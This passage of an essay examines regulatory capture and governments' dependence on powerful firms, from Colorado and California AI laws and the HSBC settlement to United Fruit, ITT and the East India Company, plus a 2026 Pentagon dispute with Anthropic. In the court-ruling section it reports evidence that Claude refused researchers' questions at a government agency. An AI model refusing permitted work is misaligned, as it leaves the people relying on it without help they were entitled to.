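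The new law drops the impact assessments and the compulsory risk programme but keeps a duty to tell people when an automated system will help make an important decision about them. Anyone refused must get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Some changes made the law tougher. It covers more banks and healthcare organisations and stops companies from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). National Law Review adds that small businesses lose their exemption. As before, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

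Carpenter and Moss's test gives an unclear answer. If the public interest lies in making companies look for discrimination before it happens, policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. If it lies in letting people learn about and challenge a decision that hurt them, the new law may serve it nearly as well. The industry lobbied, but the governor already shared its doubts, the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI, and a committee of both parties recommended the changes. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, told reporters that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Proving capture would require tracing particular deletions to particular requests from companies. Without that evidence, the episode is better described as ordinary lobbying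 that partly succeeded, and any capture was probably weak.

### Laws the industry supported and laws it fought

California's experience is harder to classify. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by Wiener that would have made large developers liable for some catastrophes and required outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which is about twelve minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its 2026 rate.

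Stigler's theory gives reason to be suspicious when a company supports a law that binds it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates the observation by Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's ideas, that even useful safety rules can favour large companies because small ones find compliance more expensive. But California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they do little to keep out small rivals. The more plausible worry is that the industry helped to defeat a strong bill and then accepted a weak law. Even that worry would need evidence that the first bill was better for the public, and many people with no stake in AI companies thought it wasn't.

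New York's legislature passed Bores's bill in 2025 over objections from technology trade groups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry's clearest defeat came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the industry had wanted the ban, although Anthropic opposed it.

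AI companies lobby hard, sometimes against each other, and have won weaker laws than legislators first proposed. They have also lost votes and elections that they spent heavily to win. Nobody has yet proved that they captured a regulator or a legislature. That is only slightly reassuring, because it took a criminal investigation to prove capture in Ohio, and AI companies haven't yet had a debt of hundreds of billions of dollars to escape.

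### Keeping officials willing to enforce

Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to regulators. He argued that changing their behaviour requires changing who supports them politically and what they get rewarded for. Moss and Carpenter review several ways to do this and warn that the research is at an early stage. Most of it is case studies, so nobody can say how much protection each measure provides.

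Some of the better evidence concerns press coverage. Alexander Dyck, Moss and Luigi Zingales found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting after journalists exposed a scandal on the issue. Mine-safety regulators have also become stricter after well-publicised disasters. But reporters need a story, and they would probably give little coverage to the choice between two measures of world output, even though it was worth $175 billion a year to the company in the earlier example.

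Regulators with their own scientists depend less on what companies tell them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the health agencies were more independent of industry. He credits their expertise and wide range of allies. A comparison of four agencies can't confirm that explanation, since gun dealers also have unusually powerful supporters in Congress.

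Judges can strike down an agency decision that lacks good evidence, and federal judges' lifetime tenure makes them hard to influence. But judicial review helps much more against a bad rule than against an agency that does nothing. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, which is the decision a company in breach of its promises would want.

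Dividing power among several enforcers deals with inaction more directly, because a company then has to win over all of them. California, for example, could sue OpenAI while Delaware was still gathering evidence. In a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, separating regulators makes collusion more expensive. But the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complex industries such as finance, even well-meaning regulators may lack the expertise to make good rules. Moss and Carpenter warn that if he is right, dividing the work among several agencies could make them more dependent on industry insiders. That matters less for suing over a broken promise than for judging whether a model is safe.

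A single federal law that overrides state laws would remove much of this protection, and Leading the Future has campaigned for one. There is a precedent in banking, where two federal regulators declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite this as a way to weaken regulation without repealing any of it. As a result, states had lost much of their power to restrain those banks' lending in the years before the 2008 crash.

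## Governments that depend on the company they must discipline

Even in a government that no company has captured, officials who want to punish a company and have the power to do so may hold back because the punishment would also hurt the country. For example, a town can close its only hospital for breaking fire rules, but the hospital's managers know this would leave the town without one.

A government could depend on an AI company if its army planned operations with the company's models, or if the country's banks and hospitals ran on them. It could also depend on the company's taxes, much as the British government relied on the East India Company's payments when it rescued the company in 1773. The company in the earlier example would owe roughly a tenth of current federal revenue in US corporate tax alone.

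### Why a heavier threat can deter less

Suppose a company can gain $10 billion by breaking a rule. The government threatens a punishment that would cost the company *P* billion dollars, but every dollar the company loses also costs the government *d* dollars in disrupted services and lost taxes. The government will punish only if its own loss, *dP*, is less than the value it places on upholding the rule. The company doesn't know that value and thinks any figure from zero to $50 billion equally likely. The chance that the government carries out its threat is then 1 − *dP*/50, or zero if *dP* exceeds 50, and the company's expected loss is

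$$P\left(1-\frac{dP}{50}\right)$$

The company obeys if this comes to more than the $10 billion it would gain.

| Government's loss per dollar of punishment | Expected loss from a $20 billion threat | From a $50 billion threat | From a $100 billion threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $19.2 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion |
| 80 cents | $13.6 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $1.50 | $8 billion | nothing | nothing |

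A government that loses only 10 cents for each dollar of punishment can frighten the company more by threatening more. At 80 cents, a $20 billion threat works, but the company knows a $100 billion threat is a bluff. Above $1.25, no threat of any size is enough.

The model leaves out reputation. A government that deals with many companies may accept a large loss to show the others that it will carry out its threats. The model also treats all punishments alike, but a fine harms a government much less than a ban, because the government receives the money and the company keeps operating. A dependent government will therefore tend to choose fines.

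### United Fruit in Guatemala

A weak state can also suffer for enforcing its laws against a company if a stronger state takes the company's side. Around 1950 the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, was Guatemala's largest landowner and employer. It controlled the main railway and the only Atlantic port, and its yearly profits of about $65 million were roughly twice the government's revenue.

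Guatemala still managed to enforce its laws for a while. After a storm in 1951, the company suspended several thousand workers, and a labour court ordered it to pay about $650,000 in back wages and took one of its estates as security, according to Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982). The company threatened to leave the country but eventually paid. President Jacobo Árbenz also set out to make the country less dependent on the company by building a highway and a port that would compete with it.

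In June 1952 Guatemala passed a land reform that took uncultivated land from large estates and paid the owners the value they had declared for tax. United Fruit had left about 85% of its land uncultivated. The government offered the company about $628,000 in bonds for the first 210,000 acres, or $3 an acre, which was the value the company had declared. The US State Department demanded $15.9 million on the company's behalf, about $75 an acre.

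The company hired the publicist Edward Bernays, who arranged tours of Guatemala for American reporters and encouraged stories about a communist takeover. Its lobbyist, Thomas Corcoran, had friends in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In 1952 the company also helped with a CIA plan to ship arms to Guatemalan rebels, but the US government called the plan off, according to *Secret History* (1999) by Nick Cullather, a historian the CIA had hired to write an internal account.

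President Dwight Eisenhower approved a new plan in August 1953. The CIA spent around $3 million and trained about 480 men under an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, who invaded in June 1954. His force fought badly, but many Guatemalan officers refused to fight it because they believed American troops would follow. Árbenz resigned on June 27. Castillo Armas took power and returned United Fruit's land.

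Historians disagree about how much the company influenced Washington's decision. Schlesinger and Kinzer treat its lobbying as central. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argues that Eisenhower's officials feared communism and would have acted anyway. He quotes the Guatemalan communist leader José Manuel Fortuny, who said that the Americans would have overthrown the government "even if we had grown no bananas". Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which a government acting on the company's orders would hardly have done. In either case, Guatemala couldn't make the company obey its land law, because American fears of communism and the company's interests both favoured removing Árbenz.

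### ITT in Chile

The American conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) owned about 70% of Chile's telephone company and valued its stake at $153 million. Salvador Allende, a socialist, promised to nationalise the telephone company if he won the September 1970 presidential election.

*Covert Action in Chile* (1975), a staff report from Frank Church's Senate committee, made public much of what is known about ITT's efforts against Salvador Allende. Before the election, ITT offered the CIA money to support Allende's conservative rival. The CIA declined to handle the money but advised ITT on how to deliver it, and the company passed at least $350,000 to the rival's campaign. After Allende came first, an ITT director who had once run the CIA offered the U.S. government up to $1 million for any plan to keep him out of office, which the government also turned down.

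On September 15 President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to stop Allende from taking office, and the agency encouraged Chilean officers who wanted to kidnap the army's commander, General René Schneider. Schneider died in a botched kidnapping in October, probably carried out by a different group of plotters. Once Allende was president, the United States cut its direct aid from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and the CIA spent about $8 million in Chile before the armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. ITT sent the White House an 18-point plan for economic pressure on Chile in October 1971. Leaked ITT papers appeared in the American press the following March, and talks over compensation soon collapsed. The military government later agreed to pay ITT about $125 million.

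The Church committee found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the 1973 coup. Peter Kornbluh, who has spent decades getting the US government to release its files, emphasises how much Washington did to create the conditions for it. Tanya Harmer's *Allende's Chile and the Inter-American Cold War* (2011) gives more weight to the Chilean military and to Brazil. The evidence that ITT influenced US policy is weaker than the company's reputation suggests, because Washington rejected its money and had decided to oppose Allende for other reasons.

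Home governments now have quieter ways to protect their companies. Canada planned to start collecting a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue on June 30, 2025. On June 27, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. Canada is a rich country with reliable courts, so a country like Kenya would probably find it even harder to tax an American AI company that Washington wanted to protect.

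### The bank that prosecutors chose not to charge

The British bank HSBC admitted in December 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million through it. The US Justice Department agreed to drop criminal charges if the bank met its conditions for five years. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profits, and no individual faced charges.

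Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, explained that a criminal conviction would almost certainly have stripped HSBC of its American banking licence and destabilised the banking system. In March 2013 his boss, Attorney General Eric Holder, told the Senate that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because it might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

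Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that the department's own money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC and that their superiors had overruled them. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had also written to warn American officials of the danger to financial stability. The staff worked for Holder's political opponents, but their report quotes internal Treasury records.

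Prosecutors relied partly on the companies to tell them how much damage a conviction would do. Breuer said in a 2012 speech that defence lawyers, chief executives and economists regularly came to his office to predict disaster if he charged their company. A company can therefore avoid charges by exaggerating what the government would lose, even if it isn't indispensable.

Predictions that HSBC would not have survived a conviction may have been wrong. People remembered that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002. But Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined public companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies, so this doesn't prove that HSBC would have survived. In 2014 Credit Suisse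 and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes and kept operating, because regulators agreed in advance not to take away their licences. That let the government convict the banks without putting them out of business, but it also made conviction much less painful for them.

It is harder to establish whether large firms escape prosecution more often than small ones. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined more than 250 agreements like HSBC's and found that prosecutors charged no individuals in about two-thirds of them. Most of the organisations that federal courts sentence have fewer than 50 employees. But small firms vastly outnumber large ones, and nobody knows how many crimes either group commits. The figures do suggest that prosecutors negotiate more often with large firms and convict small ones more often.

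### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government moved against a leading AI company even though its armed forces were relying on that company's product.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off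 a model once the military had it.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

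Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Losing the contract mattered little, since $200 million was less than two days' revenue at Anthropic's 2026 rate. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous because, read literally, it covered Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell to the military and also supply computing to Anthropic. The formal designation on March 3 was narrower and excluded Anthropic's products only from work on national security systems. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

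The government still depended on Claude while it was punishing Anthropic. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites Washington Post reports that Claude was generating proposed targets in the war with Iran, and that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. A day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed the company's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

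Dependence delayed and softened the punishment but didn't prevent it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of his order. In the model's terms, *d* was fairly low because the government could switch suppliers. If Claude had been years ahead of its rivals, Hegseth might have chosen differently or used the Defense Production Act.

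### Two courts and two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one.

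On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that it does not require malice. The dissenting judge thought it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority accepted the department's fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. It also found that the department had skipped mandatory procedures but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Unlike Lin, the majority concluded that the department designated Anthropic because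 it had refused a contract term, not because of its public criticism.

Lin's ruling still blocks the broader measures, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant this one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to a repost by Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

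### Coercion against a company's own limits

The dispute is strong evidence that the US government can still hurt a leading AI company when it wants to. Two officials did it in an afternoon with social media posts, and it took a federal judge nearly a month to stop them. The damage was smaller than Anthropic feared. The company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but might not have if Hegseth's ban on contractors had stood.

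But the government used this power to make a company drop limits the company had set for itself. Anyone who relies on a state to enforce an AI company's promises has to assume the state wants them kept. A government that wanted a windfall for its own citizens could threaten a company that planned to share it with the rest of the world, and the company might decide that breaking its promise was safer.

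Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, defends the Pentagon's insistence, arguing that a supplier critical to military missions shouldn't reserve control over lawful uses of its technology. Sylvain (2026), in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time*, sees something to admire in Anthropic's refusal, but warns that the company could change its mind tomorrow and that the public needs laws instead. He is right that these limits were weak as commitments to the public, since nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped it from dropping them. But it kept them at considerable risk to itself, which is some evidence that a pledge can survive pressure even when no court can enforce it.

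The precedent could still discourage other companies from making such pledges. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which sounds much like what Anthropic wanted. In Tillipman's reading of the published terms, the difference is that OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and policy, which the government interprets. One amendment also bans only "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, so the parties could argue over whether the ban covers information about Americans that the military collects by accident. A contractor that objects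 may wait months or years for a ruling, and by then the government has already done what the contractor objected to.

Tillipman thinks that OpenAI's technical controls may protect the public better than its contract does. OpenAI runs its models on its own cloud systems and says it can check whether the military has crossed the company's limits, whereas Anthropic had handed its models over. But the Pentagon has told its staff to prefer models without such constraints, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. Competition between suppliers made it practical for the government to punish Anthropic, and it makes it easy to replace any company that insists on its limits.

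## A company that governed: the East India Company

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because rival companies sold something similar, but in the late eighteenth century Britain had only one company that could govern Bengal. The East India Company taxed the people there, ran courts and eventually commanded an army larger than Britain's own. Parliament repeatedly made it promise to share the proceeds. The outcome of those promises is the closest historical test of benefit-sharing by a company with the powers of a state.

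### From trading posts to the government of Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later monarchs added powers, which the lawyer Courtenay Ilbert lists in *Government of India*. From 1661 the Company could judge everyone living in its settlements, send out warships, and make peace or war with any non-Christian people. A few years later the Crown granted it Bombay for a rent of £10 a year, and from 1677 it could mint coins there. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it was a kind of government long before it conquered any large territory. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman describe company-states as a way for European rulers to extend their power to places they couldn't afford to govern themselves.

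The Company's troops defeated the Nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and beat an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

For the first few years the Company took the money and maintained the army, while the Nawab's officials ran the criminal courts and Indian officials collected the taxes. In 1772 its new governor, Warren Hastings, set up a civil court and a criminal court in each district. The Company's tax collector presided over the civil court, so a landholder with a complaint about taxes had to bring it to the man who collected them. The Company had about 30,000 soldiers around that time. By 1803 it had about 260,000, twice as many as the British Army, according to an encyclopedia article, *East India Company*.

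The Company's first promises to share revenue were to the two rulers it had displaced. In 1765 it agreed to pay the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year and the Nawab about 5.4 million. By 1772 it had cut the Nawab's allowance to 1.6 million, and soon afterwards Hastings stopped paying the emperor altogether, citing his move to Delhi under the protection of the Company's rivals. Neither ruler had an army that could make the Company pay, or a court to complain to.

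### £400,000 a year for the British state

News of the *diwani* made the Company's shareholders expect a fortune. They raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767, against the directors' advice. Ministers wanted a share too, and argued with the Company over who owned Bengal's revenue. Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) quotes William Pitt, who headed the government, claiming "a mixed right to the territorial revenues between the State and the Company". Nobody in the argument suggested that the money belonged to the people who paid it. H. V. Bowen's *Revenue and Reform* (1991) describes how the two sides agreed on a payment without deciding who owned the revenue.

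Under an Act of 1767, the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year for two years and kept its territories and their revenues in return. Another Act cancelled the latest increase in the dividend. A new agreement in 1769 extended the payments for five years and let the dividend rise by up to one percentage point a year, to a maximum of 12.5%. The Company had about £3.2 million of stock, so a 12.5% dividend would pay shareholders about £400,000 a year, the same amount as the state received.

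The 1769 agreement reduced the Treasury's payment if the dividend fell below 10%. Ministers therefore had a reason to want high dividends, even if the Company had to borrow to pay them.

These payments benefited the British Treasury and, indirectly, British landowners, because the House of Commons had just cut the land tax by about £500,000 a year. The money came from Bengal, where drought led to a famine in 1769 and 1770 that, according to Ilbert, killed more than a third of the population. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda, who compares the Company with today's AI developers, puts the deaths at between one million and ten million and says the Company raised taxes while people starved. Hastings himself reported in 1772 that the previous year's net collections had exceeded those of 1768, before the famine.

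The Company was much poorer than people assumed. Mann (2002), in *From Ledger to Budget*, found that its military operations between 1754 and 1766 cost £8.5 million, while its revenues came to £6.3 million. In 1767, the year it agreed to pay the Treasury, the Company's own figures implied a total deficit of more than £5.2 million. Its officials in India kept covering their costs with bills of exchange, which London had to pay when they arrived. In the spring of 1771, bills for £1 million were on their way without the head office's knowledge.

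In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they needed for the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million at 4% interest and agreed to forgo the yearly £400,000 until the Company had repaid the loan. Within about six years, the state had lent the Company an amount equal to nearly two-thirds of the £2.2 million or so it would have received by August 1772 if the Company had paid in full. Letting the Company fail would have cost the Treasury even more, because the Treasury also collected large customs duties on the Company's tea.

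Under the terms of the loan, the Company could pay no more than a 6% dividend until it had repaid the money, and it had to submit accounts to the Treasury every six months.

### A share of whatever was left

The *East India Company Act 1793* renewed the Company's monopoly for another twenty years. It left the Indian territories with the Company "without Prejudice to the Claims of the Publick", which again postponed the question of who owned them. The Act also required the Company to pay the Treasury £500,000 a year, but only out of its surplus. Self Study History's *The Charter Act of 1793* (2020) explains that the surplus was what remained after expenses, interest, salaries and dividends, and that the Act let the Company raise its dividend to 10%.

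If *R* is the Company's revenue, *E* its expenses, *I* its interest payments and *D* its dividend, the Treasury received

$$T=\min\bigl(\pounds 500{,}000,\ \max(0,\ R-E-I-D)\bigr)$$

When the surplus was below £500,000, every extra pound the Company spent on a war took a pound from the Treasury and nothing from the shareholders. Officials in India decided most of that spending. Under Governor-General Richard Wellesley they fought Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas from 1803, and Mann finds that continuous warfare used up the whole surplus. In 1803 the Company had Indian revenues of about £13.46 million and expenses of £14.02 million, a deficit of about £550,000 before the shareholders received anything.

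The 1793 duty would have brought the Treasury £10 million over twenty years if the Company had paid it in full, but the Treasury seems to have received only about one year's worth, in the mid-1790s. The directors hadn't set out to cheat the Treasury. Many of them disliked Wellesley's wars, but a letter took about half a year to reach him. Nathaniel Smith, the Company's deputy chairman, had correctly warned in the 1780s that a plan to reduce its debts in India would fail if there was another war.

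Even an honest director would have struggled to calculate the surplus. Since 1784 the law had required the Company to give the Treasury complete accounts every year. In 1785 the directors complained that Bengal's main ledgers had no entries since 1781–82, and that the military storekeeper's books had stopped even earlier. Clerks entered the cost of wars as round sums, and they once left out more than £200,000 of interest payments. Mann suspects that staff used the military accounts to conceal private dealings. A duty to pay a share of surplus is very hard to enforce when the debtor can't or won't calculate it.

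### One lakh for education

In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but let it keep its monopoly on trade with China. The Charter Act of that year also required the Company to set aside at least one lakh (100,000) of rupees a year to support Indian literature and scholars and to teach the sciences. This was the first of the Company's public payment duties meant to benefit Indians. One lakh was worth about £10,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue the Company had collected in 1803. Like the payment to the Treasury, it came out of the surplus left after the costs of government and the interest on debt.

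The Act named no recipient and set no deadline. The Company did little with the money until 1823, when it created a committee in Calcutta to spend it.

The committee first supported teaching in Sanskrit, Arabic and Persian. In December 1823 the Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy wrote to ask the governor-general to pay for teaching in mathematics and natural science instead of a new Sanskrit college. The government built the college anyway. In 1835 Thomas Macaulay, a member of the governor-general's council, argued that the Act allowed the Company to spend the money on education in English, and the governor-general agreed. Thousands of Muslims in Calcutta signed a petition against the change. Roy and the petitioners wanted opposite things, but both could only make requests, because the Company decided for itself what the Act required.

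The shareholders were in a much stronger position. Many of them were rich, lived near Parliament and had votes. In 1833 an Act of Parliament ended the Company's remaining trade and kept it only as a government. To replace their trading profits, the Act guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, charged to the revenues of India. On £6 million of stock, that came to £630,000 a year, or 63 times the original education grant. The shareholders received it every year until 1874, when the British government bought them out at double the face value of their stock.

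### Promises the Company made as a ruler

An Indian prince with a written agreement and good lawyers could sue the Company in London, as Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah, the Nawab of the Carnatic in southeastern India, did in 1791. *Empire in Equity* (Davis 2022) recounts the case and its later influence on American judges.

The Nawab had borrowed heavily from the Company and its staff, often at very high interest. Some of his creditors were members of Parliament. In 1781, during a war with Mysore, he assigned the revenues of his territory to the Company until the war ended. It ended in 1784, but the Company's governor in Madras tried to keep the revenues, and further agreements in 1785 and 1787 didn't settle the dispute. The Nawab's lawyers asked the Court of Chancery to make the Company produce its accounts. They argued that the Company had already collected more than he owed and should pay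 him the difference, as any creditor would have to.

The Company's lawyers replied that both sides were sovereigns, that the agreement concerned peace and war, and that no English court could judge it. Lord Chancellor Thurlow rejected this in 1791 because the Company hadn't properly set out its claim to be a sovereign. As far as the documents before him showed, it was only a creation of English law. The Company then filed a fuller answer describing its later agreements with the Nawab. Thurlow had lost his office by the time the case came back, and the judges who had taken over his duties dismissed the suit on January 28, 1793. They called the agreement "not mercantile in its nature, but political". According to the summary of *Nabob of The Carnatic v East India Company*, the Company was a subject of the Crown but had acted as an independent state, under powers given by its charter and Parliament,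 so a treaty it made in that role was outside the jurisdiction of English courts.

The Nawab also petitioned the House of Commons, which took no action. He died in 1795, before the House of Lords decided his appeal. In 1801 the Company took over the government of his whole territory.

British claimants did better. Davis recounts that in the 1760s the Company refused to pay Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey, a yearly income that the Nawab of Bengal had granted him. Thurlow, then a rising lawyer, advised the Company that Chancery had no power over the matter. Other lawyers disagreed, and the Company paid Clive the income for ten years rather than risk a defeat and a public scandal. The Company also agreed to have a tribunal of commissioners examine the claims of the Nawab of the Carnatic's private creditors, many of them European, and Parliament passed an Act in 1806 to help the commissioners.

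When the Rajah of Tanjore, a small kingdom in southern India, died in 1855 without a son, the Company seized his kingdom and his private property. His eldest widow, Kamachee Boye, sued for the property in the Supreme Court of Madras and won. In July 1859 the Privy Council, the highest court for Britain's overseas possessions, reversed that decision. Its judges found hardly any legal justification for the seizure, but they held that it was an act of one state against another, so they could give no remedy. In a passage lawyers still quote from *Secretary of State in Council of India v Kamachee Boye Sahab*, Lord Kingsdown said that ordinary courts have neither the means of deciding what is right between states "nor the power of enforcing any decision" they make.

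Kingsdown was refusing to judge the British state, not acting out of fear of the Company. The Crown had taken over the Company's territories the year before, along with its protection from the courts. In 1862 the government returned the private property to the widows as a favour.

Perreau-Saussine (2008) dates the firm rule against judging such acts to the Tanjore case and finds the rulings before and after it inconsistent. In a later case, an English court refused to make the Company's successor pay the King of Oudh's debts. The Company had annexed Oudh in 1856, and the court held that it couldn't review an annexation. It added that the creditors were Indians who could sue in India. But in Court Kutchehry's *G C W Forester and Others*, the judges distinguished the Tanjore case because a landholder called the Begum Sumroo had never been a sovereign. Her heirs, unlike the Rajah's widow, could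 therefore ask a court to examine the government's claim to her land.

Some claimants asked Parliament to create a court for them. In 1856 people with rights under an old treaty with the ruler of Surat had a bill before the House of Lords. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a supporter pleaded that they wanted only "some tribunal" able to hear them, and he didn't mind which one.

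### Promises the Company made as a trader

The Company also bought goods, hired ships and borrowed money, and English judges generally treated these dealings as they would any merchant's. In *Moodalay v Morton* (1785), a merchant complained that the Company had given him the right to supply Madras with tobacco for ten years and then taken it away. The Company argued that it had acted as a government. The judge, Sir Lloyd Kenyon, said that although the Company had a sovereign's rights, it had to answer for a private contract as a private party would, and he let the suit go ahead.

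People could also sue the Company's officials. Harry Verelst, who governed Bengal from 1767 to 1769, had several Armenian merchants arrested to keep them out of a trade that British officials wanted. The merchants followed him to London, sued him and won thousands of pounds in damages. But they were suing someone who had come home, and they could afford a long sea voyage and years of litigation, which a Bengali farmer who had paid too much tax could not.

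The last important ruling on the Company's private liabilities came in 1861, after it had stopped governing. Workmen at a government dockyard in Calcutta had dropped a heavy piece of iron in the road, and a horse belonging to the P&O shipping company took fright and was injured. The Supreme Court in Calcutta held that the government had to pay, because the Company would have been liable for the same accident in a business that a private firm could run. But the court said nobody could sue over acts that only a sovereign could perform.

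The distinction protected people best when they had the least at stake. Courts would compensate a shipping line for an injured horse but would not return a Rajah's estate to his family. The distinction also let the Company argue in each case that it had acted as a ruler, which it naturally did when the sums were large.

### How Parliament took control

The Company's rescue in 1773 gave Parliament its first real chance to control the government of Bengal. The Regulating Act, which passed that year by enormous majorities, appointed a governor-general and four councillors by name and provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta whose judges the Crown would choose. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* blames the Company's crisis on bad administration and corruption in both Britain and India.

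The new court soon showed Indians that complaining was risky. In March 1775 a Bengali official named Nandakumar accused Hastings, by then governor-general, of taking bribes. Within two months he was in prison on an old charge of forgery, and in August the Supreme Court had him hanged under an English law that few people in Bengal had heard of. Historians disagree about whether Hastings arranged the prosecution, but few others came forward after it. The court did sometimes side with Indians against the Company's tax collectors, and the Company complained to London. In 1781 Parliament removed the court's authority over revenue collection and over the official acts of the governor-general and his council, so Indians with grievances about taxes lost their independent forum after only seven years.

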